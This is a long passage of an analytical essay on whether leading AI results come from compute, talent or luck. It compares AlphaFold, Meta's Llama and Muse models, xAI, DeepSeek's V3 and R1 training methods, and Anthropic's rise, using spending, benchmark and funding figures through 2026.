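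Without DeepMind, the field might have taken much longer to find the method. In 2018 AlQuraishi had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s, and the runner-up's results in 2020 roughly fit his forecast. If he was right, DeepMind brought the result forward by most of a decade, while a good rival needed only months to come close to it. That estimate is shaky because he admits that he misjudged how hard the problem was. Rivals' progress after 2018 also came partly from DeepMind's example, so the field might have moved even more slowly without it.

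RoseTTAFold suggests that Baker's academic group had enough skill and compute to build such a program once it knew roughly what to build. It doesn't show that the group could have found the design with the same resources, because following a known design avoids most of the failed experiments. Baker's group was already one of the best in the field, so a less experienced group might have needed far longer.

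DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021, so researchers no longer had to reconstruct the system. *Where to From Here?* (2022) describes how Baker's laboratory and another combined AlphaFold 2 with RoseTTAFold to examine 8.3 million pairs of yeast proteins, and identified 106 previously unknown combinations. DeepMind's technical lead was brief, but the company kept the credit for being first. Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, and Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

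## Meta, 2023 to 2026: large resources without the lead

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, could have paid for an AlphaFold team many times over and ran a respected AI laboratory, but by the end of 2026 it had never had the best language model. People often cite Meta in arguments based on compute, as the advocate of vision did in the 2023 discussion.

### Spending, chips and staff

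Meta's capital spending goes mainly on data centres and the chips inside them. It rose about fivefold between 2023 and 2026 but stayed below that of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's capital spending ($ billion) | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Alphabet's capital spending ($ billion) | 32 | 53 | 91 | 175–185 |
| Nvidia H100-class chips Meta bought | 150,000 | 224,000 | – | – |
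| The same chips, Microsoft | 150,000 | 485,000 | – | – |
| The same chips, Google | 50,000 | 169,000 | – | – |

The chip counts are estimates by the research firm Omdia, and Google's count excludes the chips it designs itself. Alphabet's forecast dates from February 2026. Meta's dates from October, when it reported spending $34.9 billion in one quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*. About 99 per cent of Meta's revenue that quarter came from its apps.

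Meta was among the companies with the most AI chips, but not clearly first. In 2024 it bought fewer than half as many of these chips as Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing power. Meta still had far more money than the labs that rented chips. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, an eighth of Meta's capital spending, though the figures aren't directly comparable because Meta's also covered buildings and chips that last several years.

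Meta didn't lack people either. The first Llama paper in 2023 had 14 authors, Llama 2 had 68, and the Llama 3 paper of 2024 credited more than 500 contributors. OpenAI had about 770 employees across all roles in late 2023. After job cuts in October 2025, Meta's AI division still employed just under 3,000 people.

### From Llama to Llama 3

Llama began as a small project at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, with many of its authors in Paris. They followed DeepMind's Chinchilla in training a smaller model on more text, and took the approach further. Their largest model had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training took about three weeks on 2,048 chips and used less than twice GPT-3's compute. A version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most tests despite being less than a tenth of its size. Meta shared Llama with researchers in February 2023, somebody leaked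 it within days, and outsiders soon built a large family of models on top of it. Measured by how much others built on it, Llama was a breakthrough, even though GPT-4 was a better model.

In July 2024, seven months after the 2023 discussion, Meta released Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters that anyone could download. Training it took up to 16,384 H100 chips and about 120 times GPT-3's compute. In Meta's own tests it was about as good as GPT-4, which had come out 16 months earlier, though OpenAI and Anthropic had released better models by that summer. Those 16 months were far shorter than the decades that the advocate of vision thought other companies might need, although Meta had the leading labs' example to follow.

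The Llama 3 team avoided risk. It chose an ordinary transformer over designs that use only part of the network for each word, because the ordinary kind was easier to train reliably. Keeping the machines running was much of the difficulty. Faults and maintenance interrupted training 466 times in one 54-day period.

### Llama 4

Meta gave up that caution with Llama 4. On 5 April 2025 it released two models, Scout and Maverick, and announced a much larger one called Behemoth. All three used the design that the Llama 3 team had rejected, in which only some of a model's parameters are active for any one word. *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025) puts Behemoth at 288 billion active parameters. The release was already late. An earlier version had fallen short of Meta's expectations, especially in reasoning and mathematics, according to *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4* (Jaiswal,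 2025). OpenAI had released reasoning models months earlier, but Llama 4 did not include one.

Maverick's test scores were disputed almost at once. The model took second place on a popular website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer, but Meta had entered an unreleased version tuned for conversation. When the site tested the public version, that version came 32nd. Sara Hooker, who coined the term "hardware lottery", and other researchers then found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. If the scores of 27 equally good models differ only by chance, the highest will on average be about two standard deviations too high. Meta could therefore have gained places by luck alone, just by testing many versions and publishing the best score.

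Critics also alleged that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the answers to standard tests. An executive who has since left the company replied that this was "simply not true", according to Fortune (2026). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit", because the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. The denial and LeCun's account can both be true, since choosing a favourable version for each test doesn't require training on the answers. LeCun had left to found a company based on a rival approach, so he had some reason to be harsh.

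Meta never released Behemoth, after moving its planned release from April to June and then to the autumn or later. *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) reported that Meta's engineers were struggling to make it much better than earlier models and that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team. Some of the trouble was common to the field. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* noted that OpenAI's GPT-5, once expected in mid-2024, was also late. But OpenAI had reasoning models to release in the meantime, while Meta had nothing comparable.

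### Why Meta fell behind

Meta's language models came from groups that competed with one another. In 2022 one FAIR team published OPT, a copy of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, while another was preparing Llama. The Information reported in 2023 that the two teams had fought over chips and that the dispute had contributed to departures. In February 2023 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set up a separate product group for generative AI, which took over Llama. FAIR continued under LeCun, Meta's most famous researcher, who argued in public that language models would never reach human-level intelligence. He complained to the Financial Times that the product group ignored FAIR's newer ideas and kept to safe, proven ones.

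His complaint fits Llama 3 better than Llama 4, which failed after several design changes. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, listed some of them in July 2025. To save compute on long texts, Behemoth's designers cut the text into blocks and, in many layers, compared words only within a block. In those layers, the first word of a block cannot be compared with the words just before it, which could hurt long chains of reasoning that cross many blocks. SemiAnalysis also reported that during the training run the team changed the rule for assigning words to parts of the network, and that nobody had enough authority to choose among competing research directions. Meta has not published an account of what went wrong.

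If SemiAnalysis is right, Behemoth's problems came more from poor research taste than from bad luck. Small test runs let a lab catch changes that look harmless on paper but spoil a large model. A lab that skips some of these tests, or can't agree on what the results mean, will fail more often, however many chips it has.

Meta may have made such mistakes because it lost experienced people. By May 2025, 11 of the first Llama paper's 14 authors had left. Two of them, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had co-founded the French lab Mistral within months of the paper. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 64 per cent of the people Meta had hired two years earlier were still there, compared with 80 per cent at Anthropic and 78 per cent at DeepMind. But OpenAI's figure was only 67 per cent, and it remained a leading lab. Departures can also result from failure, because good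 researchers have little reason to stay with a project that is going badly.

A different explanation is that Meta had fewer chips for language models than its purchases suggest. Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he had ordered so many chips to improve recommendations for Instagram's short videos, which were competing with TikTok, and that he had doubled the order in case another use emerged. Meta needs a great deal of compute to choose posts and advertisements for billions of people, and that business funds its other work. The largest Llama 3 run used fewer than 5 per cent of the 350,000 H100s that Zuckerberg expected Meta to own by the end of 2024. However, some of those chips arrived after training had finished, and the figure excludes smaller experiments.

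How much this matters depends on what share of its chips Meta uses for research, which it doesn't disclose. If a company has three times as many chips as a rival that uses half of its own for research, it loses its advantage in the lottery only if it uses a sixth or less of its chips for research. That is possible for a company that makes its money from advertising, so Meta's total chip count isn't enough to show that it had an advantage. But a shortage of chips for research doesn't explain why Behemoth disappointed, since Meta had enough compute to give it a very large training run. DeepSeek also released a strong reasoning model three months before Llama 4, with far fewer chips than Meta had.

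In the formula of experiments times success rate, time spent on advertising lowers the number of experiments, while feuds, departures and poor choices lower the success rate. The evidence for the second set of problems is stronger, but much of it comes from people who had left Meta or who spoke anonymously after a failure. Insiders at a successful lab might tell similar stories, but few reporters would ask them.

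Meta's failure to lead is also less surprising than it looks. Suppose Meta ran a fifth of the experiments at the leading labs. If luck alone decided which lab made each breakthrough, Meta would miss all of the next five about a third of the time. If it ran half of the experiments, it would miss all five only 3 per cent of the time, but nobody has suggested its share was that large. People also picked Meta as an example because it had disappointed, which is survivorship bias in reverse. The fall from Llama 3 to Llama 4 is better evidence, because Meta lost ground while its spending grew quickly.

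### Can a company buy talent?

Zuckerberg responded to Llama 4 by replacing most of the people in charge. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta then offered researchers at other labs pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people got offers of that size, and that the money was not all a signing bonus.

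Some offers were larger. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, reportedly turned down about $125 million over four years, then accepted about $250 million after meeting Zuckerberg. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, became the new division's chief scientist. Zuckerberg also reportedly tried and failed to acquire Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of another start-up, reportedly refused an offer worth as much as $1.5 billion over six years, though he joined Meta a few months later.

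Despite the money, at least two recruits from OpenAI went back there within about a month. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division but spared the small group of new recruits working on the next large model. LeCun left soon afterwards. Wang was still in charge in April 2026, when the division released its first model, Muse Spark.

Capital Brief's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, first model from Zuckerberg’s superintelligence team* reports that Meta built the model in nine months. Unlike Llama, it was not available to download. Meta's own tests put it narrowly ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in a few areas, such as hard questions about health. According to Particle.news' *Meta Launches Muse Spark, a Proprietary Model From Superintelligence Labs*, Meta also said that Muse Spark matched Llama 4 Maverick on key abilities with less than a tenth of the compute. Only part of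 that gain came from the new team's work, because the whole field was learning to train equally good models with several times less compute each year.

### How good the Muse models are

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into a single index. It has changed the tests more than once, so the scores below are comparable only within a row.

| 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Top model at the time | Score |
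|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| November | Muse Wonder | 44 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |

The September score put Meta third, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), though only Meta's partners could use that version. Muse Wonder followed on 12 October, in a standard version and a stronger one called Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents both as the product of an overhaul that began fourteen months earlier, and says Meta trained them at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre. Announcing Meta's (2026) quarterly results, Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model", although in 2024 he had described Llama 3.1 as the first open model at the frontier. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full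 Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reported that Full scored 56, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Two weeks later that order reversed. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that tests with private questions or answers made up 60 per cent of it. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on the new version. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, followed by a Google model with 50, so Muse Wonder Full can't have scored more than 50, if it got an overall score at all. Labs find it harder to tune a model to private tests, even by accident, which may have hurt Meta. But the new index also gave more weight to scientific work, and Muse Wonder Full came first on one of its nine tests, which involves working with documents.

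The ordinary Muse Wonder scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 led at the time with 58, and Anthropic's next model, Fable 5.2, then raised the top score to 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. So a third of Meta's 21-point gap appeared within a month of Muse Wonder's release. Muse Wonder is cheaper to run than Fable 5.2, at $6.95 per task compared with $26.54, but price doesn't explain the gap, because OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task.

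Meta does better with small models. In December 2026 its Muse Ember 1.1 scored 41 at $0.08 per task, making it the cheapest model with a score of 30 or more, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember 1.1 scores 41 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). It was three points behind Muse Wonder at about a ninetieth of the cost. Zuckerberg had said in July that Meta was focusing on strong models at very low cost, which makes sense for a company with 3.6 billion daily users. By that standard the overhaul had succeeded, at least for the moment.

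The overhaul is a poor test of how much talent matters, because Meta bought chips and hired people at the same time. Its capital spending nearly doubled between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). The recruits also knew how other labs trained their models, so Meta may have paid for rivals' existing methods as well as for skill at finding new ones. Still, it went from the failure of Behemoth to third place on one index in about sixteen months. For the dispute about closing labs, that suggests a rich company could rebuild much of what the leaders know if their staff were looking for work, but not that it would make the next discovery first.

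### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven colleagues, many of them from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, and relied even more openly on hardware. In 2024 the company built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days, then doubled it in another 92. Its models improved just as quickly. Grok 3 reached the top of the chatbot voting site in February 2025, and Grok 4 led Artificial Analysis's index that July, two years after xAI announced itself. But by February 2026 half of the twelve founders had left, and in March the press reported that the last of Musk's co-founders had gone too. Musk said that xAI had not been built right the first time and needed rebuilding. When Artificial Analysis introduced its new index in October, no Grok model was among the six highest scorers, and xAI had by then handed one of its data centres over to Anthropic. Fast building didn't keep xAI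 in the lead, but it did get a new lab there within two years, which Meta's larger budget had not done.

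## DeepSeek and Anthropic: two labs that began small

Meta and xAI had more money or chips than nearly anyone, yet neither kept a lead. People who think direction matters more than resources often contrast them with DeepSeek and Anthropic. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with about 200 people, released a model in January 2025 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. A small group from OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and it had the top-ranked model at the end of 2026. Both labs started with few staff, but each also had advantages that most small teams lack.

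### A hedge fund's chips

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that trades Chinese shares with computer models. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, began buying graphics chips to develop these models years before ChatGPT. By 2022 the fund had a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s that cost roughly a billion yuan. That October the US government barred exports of the A100 and the newer H100 to China. When Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, it therefore had access to one of China's few large stocks of advanced chips, and High-Flyer, which owned it, didn't need outside investors.

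Nvidia responded to the export limits with the H800, which calculates about as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips at less than half the speed. A year later, the US government barred the H800 too. DeepSeek used H800s for its best-known models, so it benefited from a gap in the rules that nobody could have counted on.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 core contributors to the company's first full reasoning model and more than 170 others. Liang told the Chinese publication Waves in 2024 that most of his researchers were recent graduates or only a few years into their careers, and that they could use the chips without approval. That sounds more like Google Brain in 2017 than OpenAI during its work on GPT-3. He also said money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

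### How V3 saved compute

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, the language model it used as the base for its reasoning model. Training V3 took about ten times as much compute as GPT-3 but only a twelfth as much as the largest Llama 3.1 model, which V3 outperformed in DeepSeek's own tests. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how DeepSeek achieved this.

The largest saving came from a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary transformer layer, attention moves information between words, and then a second network processes each word separately. In most of V3's layers, DeepSeek replaced that second network with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One processes every word. The model scores the other 256 for each word, picks the eight with the highest scores and adds up their weighted outputs. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one word,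 and the amount of calculation depends on the smaller number.

The experts sit on different chips, so if too many words go to one expert, the other chips have to wait. Engineers usually prevent this by penalising uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, the program lowers the number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The number affects which experts the model picks, but not how much weight their outputs get.

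V3 also needs less memory for attention. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier words to avoid computing them again, and in long conversations this takes up a great deal of a chip's memory. V3 stores a shorter list for each word,

c = W × h

where h is the list of numbers that represents the word, and W is a table, learned in training, that shortens it to 512 numbers. Two more tables rebuild the keys and values from c when the model needs them. With 64 further numbers for the word's position, V3 stores 576 numbers per word in each layer, compared with 32,768 for standard attention of the same size. This makes the model much cheaper to run, though it does less to reduce the cost of training. Liang told Waves that the method began as one young researcher's personal interest, and that DeepSeek then formed a team which spent months getting it to work.

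The third method was low-precision arithmetic. Labs usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's multiplication, which in theory doubles the speed. But eight bits can represent only 256 values. If one number in a table is very large, the program has to stretch the scale to fit it, which rounds many small numbers to zero. DeepSeek gave each group of 128 numbers its own scale, so an extreme value reduces precision only within its group. The engineers also found that the H800 didn't keep running totals precisely enough, with errors of up to nearly 2 per cent in one test. They fixed this by moving the totals to a more precise part of the chip at regular intervals. They also kept the most sensitive steps, such as attention, at higher precision.

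Because the links between H800s were slow and the experts were spread over many machines, the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule that let the chips do both at once, and limited each word to experts on at most four machines.

Most of the ideas behind V3 were already public. Google's researchers, including Noam Shazeer, had published large mixture-of-experts models years before. V3 also learned to predict more than one future word at a time, an idea that researchers at Meta had published in 2024. DeepSeek improved these methods and made them work together in one large training run.

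DeepSeek prepared carefully for V3's main training run. It had already used the experts and the compressed memory in its previous model, V2. It also tested 8-bit training on two smaller models, for about a trillion tokens each, and their prediction error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the error in 16-bit training. The main run then finished without the team having to return to an earlier saved version. If SemiAnalysis's account is right, Meta changed an important part of Behemoth's design in the middle of training. The comparison suggests that research taste mattered more than luck or chip counts, although failed runs at DeepSeek would be less likely to become public.

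### How R1 learned to reason

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it said the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but it kept the details secret. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards good results, and training makes the behavior that led to them more likely.

DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, started from V3 before V3 had learned to hold a conversation. Guo and colleagues gave it no worked examples. For each question the model generated 16 answers, and a program checked each final result against the known solution or ran the model's code on a set of tests. Correct answers earned a reward, as did answers in the right format. The team then compared each answer with the other 15:

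advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, leaving aside the reward for format. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the words in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so the team needed hard problems that the model could sometimes solve. An older method trains a second large model to estimate how well an answer is going, which takes much more compute.

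R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its answers also grew much longer. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, because answers in which the model checked earlier steps were more often right.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make the finished model, R1, the team first trained on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then trained on about 800,000 more examples, covering writing and general questions as well as reasoning, and did a last round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, compared with 79.2 for o1. It did worse than o1 on graduate-level science questions and much worse on short factual ones.

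The paper credits two researchers, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, with showing that rewards for correct results were enough to produce long reasoning. The result looks much less like luck given what other labs were doing. Moonshot, another Chinese start-up, published a similar method in the same week, and Alibaba had released a preview of its own reasoning model two months earlier. After o1, several groups knew what to aim for. Guo and colleagues think that a good base model already has much of the ability, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute bring it out.

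### What $5.6 million paid for

V3 became famous for its low cost. Newspapers reported that DeepSeek had matched American labs for under $6 million, and on 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value. The cost figure came from a table in the V3 report. The R1 paper later gave cost figures for the reasoning model too.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
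| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Generating examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The first three rows add up to the famous $5.576 million, the cost of renting 2,048 chips for about two months at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. Buying those chips at $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million. The V3 report says its figure excludes earlier research and experiments with the design and the data. The figure also excludes salaries. The $10,000 for final adjustments looks low because V3 learned from answers generated by an early R1-type model, whose cost is not included in V3's total. R1's figures also exclude the team's preparatory experiments with a smaller model on A100s.

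Denain and Wu's estimates for other labs give a rough idea of what the experiments might have cost. If V3's run took the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as final runs did at the three companies they studied, all of that compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had together spent about $1.6 billion on servers, for some 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including slower versions made for China. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because servers last for years and High-Flyer used some of them for trading.

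Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that month that V3 cost roughly what he would have expected. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months before V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. Amodei ran a competitor and wanted stricter export limits, but his point about the trend holds up reasonably well. V3's training run was cheap, but it depended on a stock of chips and several years of engineering that a new team with $6 million could not have bought.

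### The accusation of copying

American officials attribute DeepSeek's low costs to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies used resellers to get around regional blocks and made distillation the core of their strategy. They also call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of data obtained this way. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

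The dates weaken the September accusation's case about V3 and R1. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. But DeepSeek's (2026) list of releases dates V3 to 26 December 2024 and R1 to 20 January 2025, and no more than three of the twelve were available by then. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of both models that DeepSeek released later in 2025. Their public evidence doesn't show that the original R1, which surprised many people, came from copying.

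Guo and colleagues deny deliberate copying in V3's first stage of training. They say they used only ordinary web pages and e-books. They add that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. They also say DeepSeek's own models generated most of the later examples for R1. Outsiders can't check either statement without the training data.

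In February 2026, Anthropic, which can see its own traffic, attributed about 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, compared with 13 million to MiniMax. Even if DeepSeek had kept every one, they would amount to less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used for R1. The count includes only exchanges from accounts that Anthropic identified, and DeepSeek may have used other companies' models more.

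Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials, in talks with the United States, had defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view fits DeepSeek better. A model can learn to write good code or explain a proof from another model's answers, but those answers don't contain instructions for training with 8-bit numbers or keeping 2,048 chips busy. R1-Zero's rise on AIME also came from checking its own answers. Distillation could still explain a good part of how DeepSeek's later models stayed close to the leading models.

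### Popular, but no longer near the front

In January 2025, R1 tied for first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model on the chatbot voting site, once the site corrected for style. DeepSeek has not kept that position. In April 2026 it previewed a large version of V4 with 1.6 trillion parameters and a smaller one called Flash, according to *DeepSeek V4正式版来了，新能力浮出水面，性价比之王开战* (Dale, 2026). An improved Flash with 552 billion parameters followed in September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that anyone can download the new Flash and that DeepSeek charges $0.60 per million output tokens at off-peak times.

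In *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, 杨 (2026) reports that the October version of this model scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's new index, 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 behind Anthropic's much smaller Haiku 5.5. Another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. DeepSeek did better on a test in which the maintainers of real software projects judge whether they would accept a model's changes, scoring highest among models with downloadable parameters.

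Customers like the price. In the last week of November, this model processed 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. That was about 40 per cent of the service's traffic, according to 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*. OpenRouter doesn't count requests that go directly to a company, so its figures are weak evidence about the whole market. The top ten models on the quality index that week all came from outside China.

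Perhaps DeepSeek's efficiency took it to the front when a few thousand chips were enough, and labs with more chips overtook it when training became more expensive. That would fit what Liang said about the chip ban. But DeepSeek may also have chosen to compete on price, and Flash is its cheaper line, so Flash's score understates what the company can do.

The hedge fund's money and its A100s came before V3 and R1. DeepSeek took its first outside investment in June 2026, some seventeen months after R1. That round raised over $7 billion, with Liang putting in a controlling share himself, according to Dina (2026) in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that a later round brought nearly $16 billion more, some of it from state-backed institutions. Liang repeatedly told investors that AGI was still the goal,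 according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

### The people who left OpenAI

Anthropic started with less hardware than DeepSeek but much more experience. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left in December 2020 after disagreements over safety and how the company was run. His sister Daniela and about a dozen colleagues left around the same time, and they founded Anthropic early in 2021. At least eight of the 31 people who wrote the GPT-3 paper joined them, including Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had found the curve that guided the project. Hardly anyone else had trained a model of that size.

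The founders' record attracted money before they had a product. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, enough to pay for about 25 training runs like GPT-3's at Gwern's estimate of $5 million each. In April 2022, when it had about 40 employees, it raised another $580 million. About $500 million of that came from Sam Bankman-Fried and others at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, which collapsed seven months later. The timing was a very large piece of circumstantial luck, because if Anthropic had sought the money at the end of that year, it would have had to find another backer during a panic.

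Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It held Claude back until March 2023, partly because it didn't want to set off a race, and OpenAI got the credit and the users because it released first. Two groups of researchers with very similar training had built very similar chatbots within a few months of each other, as the theory of simultaneous discovery would predict.

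Claude first took the lead in March 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on the chatbot voting site. Anthropic had several hundred employees by then and was still much smaller than Google, but two of the world's largest cloud companies were funding it. Amazon had committed $4 billion and Google more than $2 billion. xAI had more chips and took less time to reach the lead.

### Betting on code

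Anthropic focused on coding earlier and more consistently than its main rivals. The tests DeepSeek published with R1 give an outsider's view of the result of that focus, because they include a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing faults in real software (% solved) | 50.8 | 38.8 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Programming contests (% of human entrants beaten) | 20.3 | 23.6 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
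| AIME mathematics contest (% correct) | 16.0 | 9.3 | 79.2 | 79.8 |

Claude did far worse than the reasoning models in contests but slightly better at the work programmers do for a living. It was also well ahead of GPT-4o, which, like Claude, answered without a long chain of reasoning. This looks like the result of choosing what to train for, since a generally stronger model would have done better on all three tests.

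Code was a good choice because a program can check whether it works, which makes it suited to the kind of reinforcement learning that produced R1. Businesses will also pay for it, and better coding models help a lab's own engineers with their research. Anthropic did not pursue some things its rivals did, such as generating pictures and video.

However, the idea was publicly known. OpenAI had released a coding model, Codex, in 2021, and it powered GitHub's popular assistant for programmers. OpenAI led this market but failed to keep its lead. Anthropic also did not plan everything. Its most successful coding product, Claude Code, began in 2024 as an experiment by one engineer, Boris Cherny, and spread among his colleagues before the company offered it to customers in 2025. By that November, it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

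Anthropic's decision to focus on code could still have been a lucky bet. Start-ups such as Poolside and Magic also focused entirely on coding models and raised hundreds of millions of dollars each, but neither has caught up with the leading labs. Anthropic's focus may have worked only because it already had a strong general model, experience and money.

Coding made up only a quarter of the index on which Claude Fable 5.2 came first in November 2026. Anthropic's early focus on coding may have contributed less through coding scores than through revenue, which helped it attract investors and pay for compute. The company raised $30 billion in February 2026 alone.

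### Were they small-team wins?

SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 advanced chips when R1 came out. Meta had bought about 374,000 in the previous two years. If both had used all their chips for research and each chip had been equally likely to produce the breakthrough, DeepSeek would have come first 12 per cent of the time. But few people outside China had picked out DeepSeek beforehand, so the chances of similar labs matter too. If five other Chinese labs had been the same size, one of the six would have beaten Meta 45 per cent of the time. R1 by itself is modest evidence against the lottery model. V3's low compute is better evidence because it directly measures how much DeepSeek got out of each chip.

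Anthropic's first place in 2026 was not an upset. In a lottery weighted by Epoch AI's estimates of each lab's compute use, Anthropic would come first against OpenAI and Google DeepMind 27 per cent of the time. It had several top-ranked models that autumn, but each built on the one before, so they don't count as separate draws.

Anthropic's access to so much compute is harder to attribute to luck. Its founding group had just built GPT-3, so an observer in 2021 could have picked them out in advance, without having to account for all the other start-ups that might have succeeded instead. The same people reached the front of the field at two companies, and they started the second without the first's chips, code or data. This is some of the best evidence in this history that skill matters. However, their reputation also helped, because investors who had seen GPT-3 gave them money that an equally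 able but unknown team could not have raised.

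## Focused projects that failed: the Fifth Generation, Cyc and recent start-ups

The AlexNet team, DeepMind's protein group and OpenAI in its GPT-3 years each concentrated on one thing and succeeded. People retell these stories because they ended well, but many equally determined projects failed.

Suppose 20 labs each put everything into a single direction, and 2 succeed while 18 fail. A journalist who interviews only the winners will find that both were focused and may recommend focus to everyone else, even though only one focused lab in ten succeeded. To judge whether that is a good rate, the journalist needs to know how unfocused labs did. If there were no unfocused labs, both winners would have been focused even if focus was useless. If 20 unfocused labs had also started and all had failed, focus would look much better, but luck could still explain the result, because two winners drawn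 at random from all 40 labs would both be focused 24 per cent of the time.

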